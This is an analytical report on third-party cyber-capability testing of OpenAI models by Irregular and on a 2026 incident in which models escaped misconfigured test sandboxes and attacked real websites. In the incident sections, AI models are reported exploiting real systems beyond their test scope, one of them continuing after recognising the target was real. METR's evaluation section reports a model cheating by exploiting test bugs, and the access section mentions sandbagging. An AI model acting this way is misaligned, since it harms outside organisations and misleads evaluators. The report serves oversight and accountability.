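The test settings changed most between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The turn limit rose from 50 to 1,000, and the model could now summarise earlier work when its context window filled, which let it continue for much longer. The average score on vulnerability challenges rose from 35% to 80%, even though Irregular had dropped the easy ones. Some of the improvement surely came from the model, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular published a run of GPT-5 at 1,000 turns that would show how much.

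### What OpenAI cited for Critical

OpenAI had added controls to Astra before settling on the rating. When it announced in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI said it was monitoring the model in all agentic uses, including training and evaluation, and would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test it.

OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which doesn't mention Irregular. All the evidence it gives there is from its own testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it made a second set from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and used two zero-days that it discovered during the test. OpenAI's experts also set Astra to work on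 a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives more detail on the expert-led tests. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but not suggest ideas or directions. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

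This card does include Irregular in the evidence for the Critical rating. Under expert-led assessments, OpenAI lists its own browser and operating system tests and adds that it "also conducted third-party testing with Irregular". None of its explanations for the High ratings had named the firm in this way. But OpenAI doesn't say in the card what Irregular's results contributed, and it had explained the rating two days earlier without them. Irregular reported running the tests without public internet access, after a misconfiguration had let models reach the internet in an earlier evaluation that OpenAI disclosed.

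They do help with one problem in OpenAI's case. OpenAI had used VulnLMP to argue that Sol was below Critical, but it retired that test before Astra's card and published no result for Sol on the new expert-led tests. The change from "no complete exploit" to "complete exploit" therefore involves a different test as well as a different model. FrontierCyber compares the two models directly on real products. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test based mostly on zero-days, also compares them directly, and there Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

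### Hardened and fully hardened

Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with the Critical rating. That rating requires either working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or novel attacks on "hardened targets". OpenAI did report successful attacks on hardened software.

The two findings can both be true. Neither organisation defines its term, and "fully hardened" may well be a stricter standard than the framework's "hardened". The tests also differed. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total with many subagents, whereas Irregular did not publish how long its runs lasted or how many subagents it allowed. A success under generous conditions shows that the model has the ability, and failures on other targets don't disprove that. Irregular got its browser result with the content sandbox turned off,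 while OpenAI's exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

The word "many" is harder to satisfy. OpenAI reported complete attacks on one browser and one operating system in its expert-led tests. The Sandbox Bench targets add some breadth, but OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on that software alone. Irregular's zero-days add more, but their targets weren't fully hardened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to find and exploit flaws "across many well-protected systems", but omits the framework's requirement that the exploits be "of all severity levels" and the systems critical. OpenAI also didn't say which of the two routes Astra had met, although this description follows the first.

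OpenAI's tests make it plausible that Astra could do the same to other hardened systems, and waiting for many such successes before adding safeguards would be a bad idea. But OpenAI is making a judgement when it extrapolates from two targets to "many". It acknowledged a similar judgement with GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that it couldn't be certain the model was High, whereas it stated outright that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Irregular's results show a large increase in risk, but they wouldn't justify that statement on their own.

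## The July 2026 incident and how outsiders judge the assessments

On 29 July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during a test that should have run in a simulation cut off from the internet. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 4 August, without naming the model or saying when the attack took place. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI's post names Sol only in connection with a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

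### What happened

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company. Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the fictional company's name matched a real domain. The model mistook the real website for its target and got in through a basic security flaw. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI stressed that this was neither a sophisticated escape from a sandbox nor a zero-day attack. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way. Neither company has named the site's owner or said how much data the model reached.

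Irregular gave its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents* on 14 August. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the simulated target's internal addresses. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, usually after hundreds of turns, models targeted the real domain. Irregular put the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It blamed the name clash on "human oversight", saying it normally checks that a fictional name isn't in use but had missed this little-known domain.

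On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That case was separate from Irregular's tests, but it prompted Anthropic, one of Irregular's customers, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic discovered, before Irregular did, that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic notified the firm on 27 July. It later found a fourth case, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also reached real systems in the firm's tests.

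Irregular paused the evaluations, disabled the affected scenario and had the affected parties notified. It also promised to review more of what models do manually and to recheck fictional names before each run. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular at first also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new containment process. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests.

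Irregular also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. On 3 November, EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reported that the paper had no publication date, and there was no sign of it by early December. AISI responded faster to its own incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests. It described these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and resumed most of its testing.

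### Whether the earlier scores are still good

The incident was a failure of containment, in which a model reached systems that it should not have been able to reach. Nobody has shown that any of Irregular's published scores misrepresent what the models can do, which would be a failure of measurement. But neither OpenAI nor Irregular discussed the scores in their accounts of the incident, so there is also no published check that the scores are right.

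The attacks themselves can hardly have affected the overall results, because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Reversing the result of every affected run would change an overall average by less than 0.01 percentage points, although it could change the score for one scenario with few attempts by more.

The open connection is a greater concern because a model could have used it to download tools or look things up without attacking anyone, which would have inflated the scores. Irregular's count would not include such runs. The models were told that they had no internet access, which probably discouraged them from trying, but some found the connection anyway. Scores could also have been too low. In two of Anthropic's cases, the model turned to the internet after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. If a fault in the environment caused that trouble, the failure is weak evidence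 of the model's ability.

Irregular traced the problem to its suite of multi-stage scenarios. It didn't name the suite, but the description fits CyScenarioBench, on which OpenAI's models made rapid progress between February and July 2026. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so the connection may have been open for some or all of that period. Irregular hasn't published the dates or a list of affected tests. It wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection therefore affected more than one scenario, though the name clash may have been confined to one.

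The best evidence on the scores comes from September, when Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra without public internet access and also published new scores for Sol. Sol's scores had changed, so Irregular probably retested it under the same conditions. If so, losing internet access barely changed Sol's average on the scenarios. Its atomic scores fell slightly, which might reflect the lost connection, but GPT-5.2-Codex's had also fallen between two earlier runs. The comparison is imperfect because CyScenarioBench had lost a scenario, which may well be the one that Irregular disabled. Still, it gives no sign that internet access was behind the models' progress.

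The incident is more damaging as evidence about the firm's quality control. The connection seems to have gone unnoticed for months, and Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Testers need the same kind of review to catch measurement errors, such as those caused by broken tools or cheating.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and it concedes that manual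 review alone can't cover all the logs. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he discussed the incident.

### What outsiders have said

Outsiders have written little about Irregular's findings on OpenAI's models. In April, the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* led with AISI's cyber results. Most commentary on Irregular concerns the incident and how the firm explained it.

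The harshest criticism appears in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said the firm's account contained "a lot of marketing spin". He objected to its claim that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", since several incidents can share a cause. He also noted that Irregular had explained the name clash in different ways, describing a mistake in its checks but also pointing out that the domain was obscure and that new domains appear all the time. Repeating the checks before each run would help with new domains, but not with one the firm had missed.

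"Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward said. This is largely fair, since Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total, which models were involved or when the incidents happened. After its own tests went wrong, AISI had named the models and published the number of incidents and the times of detection. But The Record was mistaken in one of its criticisms, that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the affected third parties. The firm had said so in the same post.

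Irregular also wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Google confirmed its incidents only in September, although Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. A week before its post, Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular may have been protecting Google's confidentiality, but its wording implied that the public list of affected clients was complete.

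Other experts disagreed about how avoidable the failure was. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and suggested that testers who follow every existing best practice may still need new ones. Mittelsteadt has the better argument here, because Irregular itself believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

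Constantin argued that one misconfigured environment reveals a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would reveal something about the models' capability. OpenAI's account supports her reading, since its model mistook the site for part of the exercise. But the models' behaviour also mattered, because Anthropic reported that one of its older models kept attacking after recognising that the system was real.

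Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, said in the New York Times that companies like Irregular were needed but that testers needed better safeguards. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, compared current handling of AI to Marie Curie handling radium with bare hands. Frenkel's article, *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, wrongly presents the Hugging Face attack as one of Irregular's tests. It also quotes a security executive who likened the hacks to months of work by state-backed attackers. The attack in Irregular's test of OpenAI's model relied on a basic flaw, so the comparison doesn't fit that case.

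### Payment, access and approval

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, which can be money, free use of its models or other subsidies. Some decline it. OpenAI says the compensation never depends on the results, but it doesn't say what Irregular receives.

Irregular has a reason to keep its customer happy even if its payment doesn't depend on results. Omer Nevo, the firm's co-founder, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that Irregular had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had become stronger. He also said that the firm was helping to train models to be safer, but didn't say which developers he meant. If Irregular helps to train a model that it later assesses, it is partly checking its own work. The overall effect of commercial pressure is unclear, because OpenAI might prefer mild findings,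 but a company that sells AI security also benefits when models look dangerous.

OpenAI's outside testers can get early and less restricted versions of a model, along with selected results from OpenAI's own tests. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. This helps them spot a model that is deliberately underperforming, which matters when a low score is treated as reassuring. METR had this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI hasn't said whether Irregular gets it.

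OpenAI also controls what testers can publish. Testers submit their work for review and sign non-disclosure agreements. Under sample contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, a tester may use its work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. Irregular's contract may differ, but under these terms the firm would need permission to publish its findings on an unreleased model or reveal what OpenAI pays it.

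Irregular's pages on its assessments add some detail to OpenAI's system cards, but no public report on any OpenAI model seems to include the results for each challenge, the number of attempts and the transcripts. OpenAI may have received reports with these details privately.

### The comparison with METR

METR works under similar restrictions but tells its readers more about them. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

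This doesn't make METR independent of OpenAI, but it lets readers judge how much the approval process could have affected the report. METR also published its conflicting estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. The finances differed too in at least one case, as METR took no payment for its six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

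Some of the secrecy around Irregular's work is justified. If the firm published its challenges, developers could train on the solutions, deliberately or not, and later scores would mean little. Publishing details of unpatched flaws in real products would help attackers. METR also considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical information.

Irregular has also published criticism of the models, such as GPT-5's unreliability, so OpenAI's review doesn't remove everything unfavourable. But evidence that a model is weak at hacking is also reassuring about its safety. Irregular's warning that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems is better evidence of candour, although OpenAI had already rated that model Critical.

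The need to keep tests secure and unpatched flaws secret can't explain why readers aren't given the number of attempts, the margin of error or the dates of the affected runs. Another organisation could check any sensitive details in confidence. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing such a review of its own incidents with METR, including access to all the transcripts. OpenAI could arrange the same for Irregular's assessments without making any of the challenges public.
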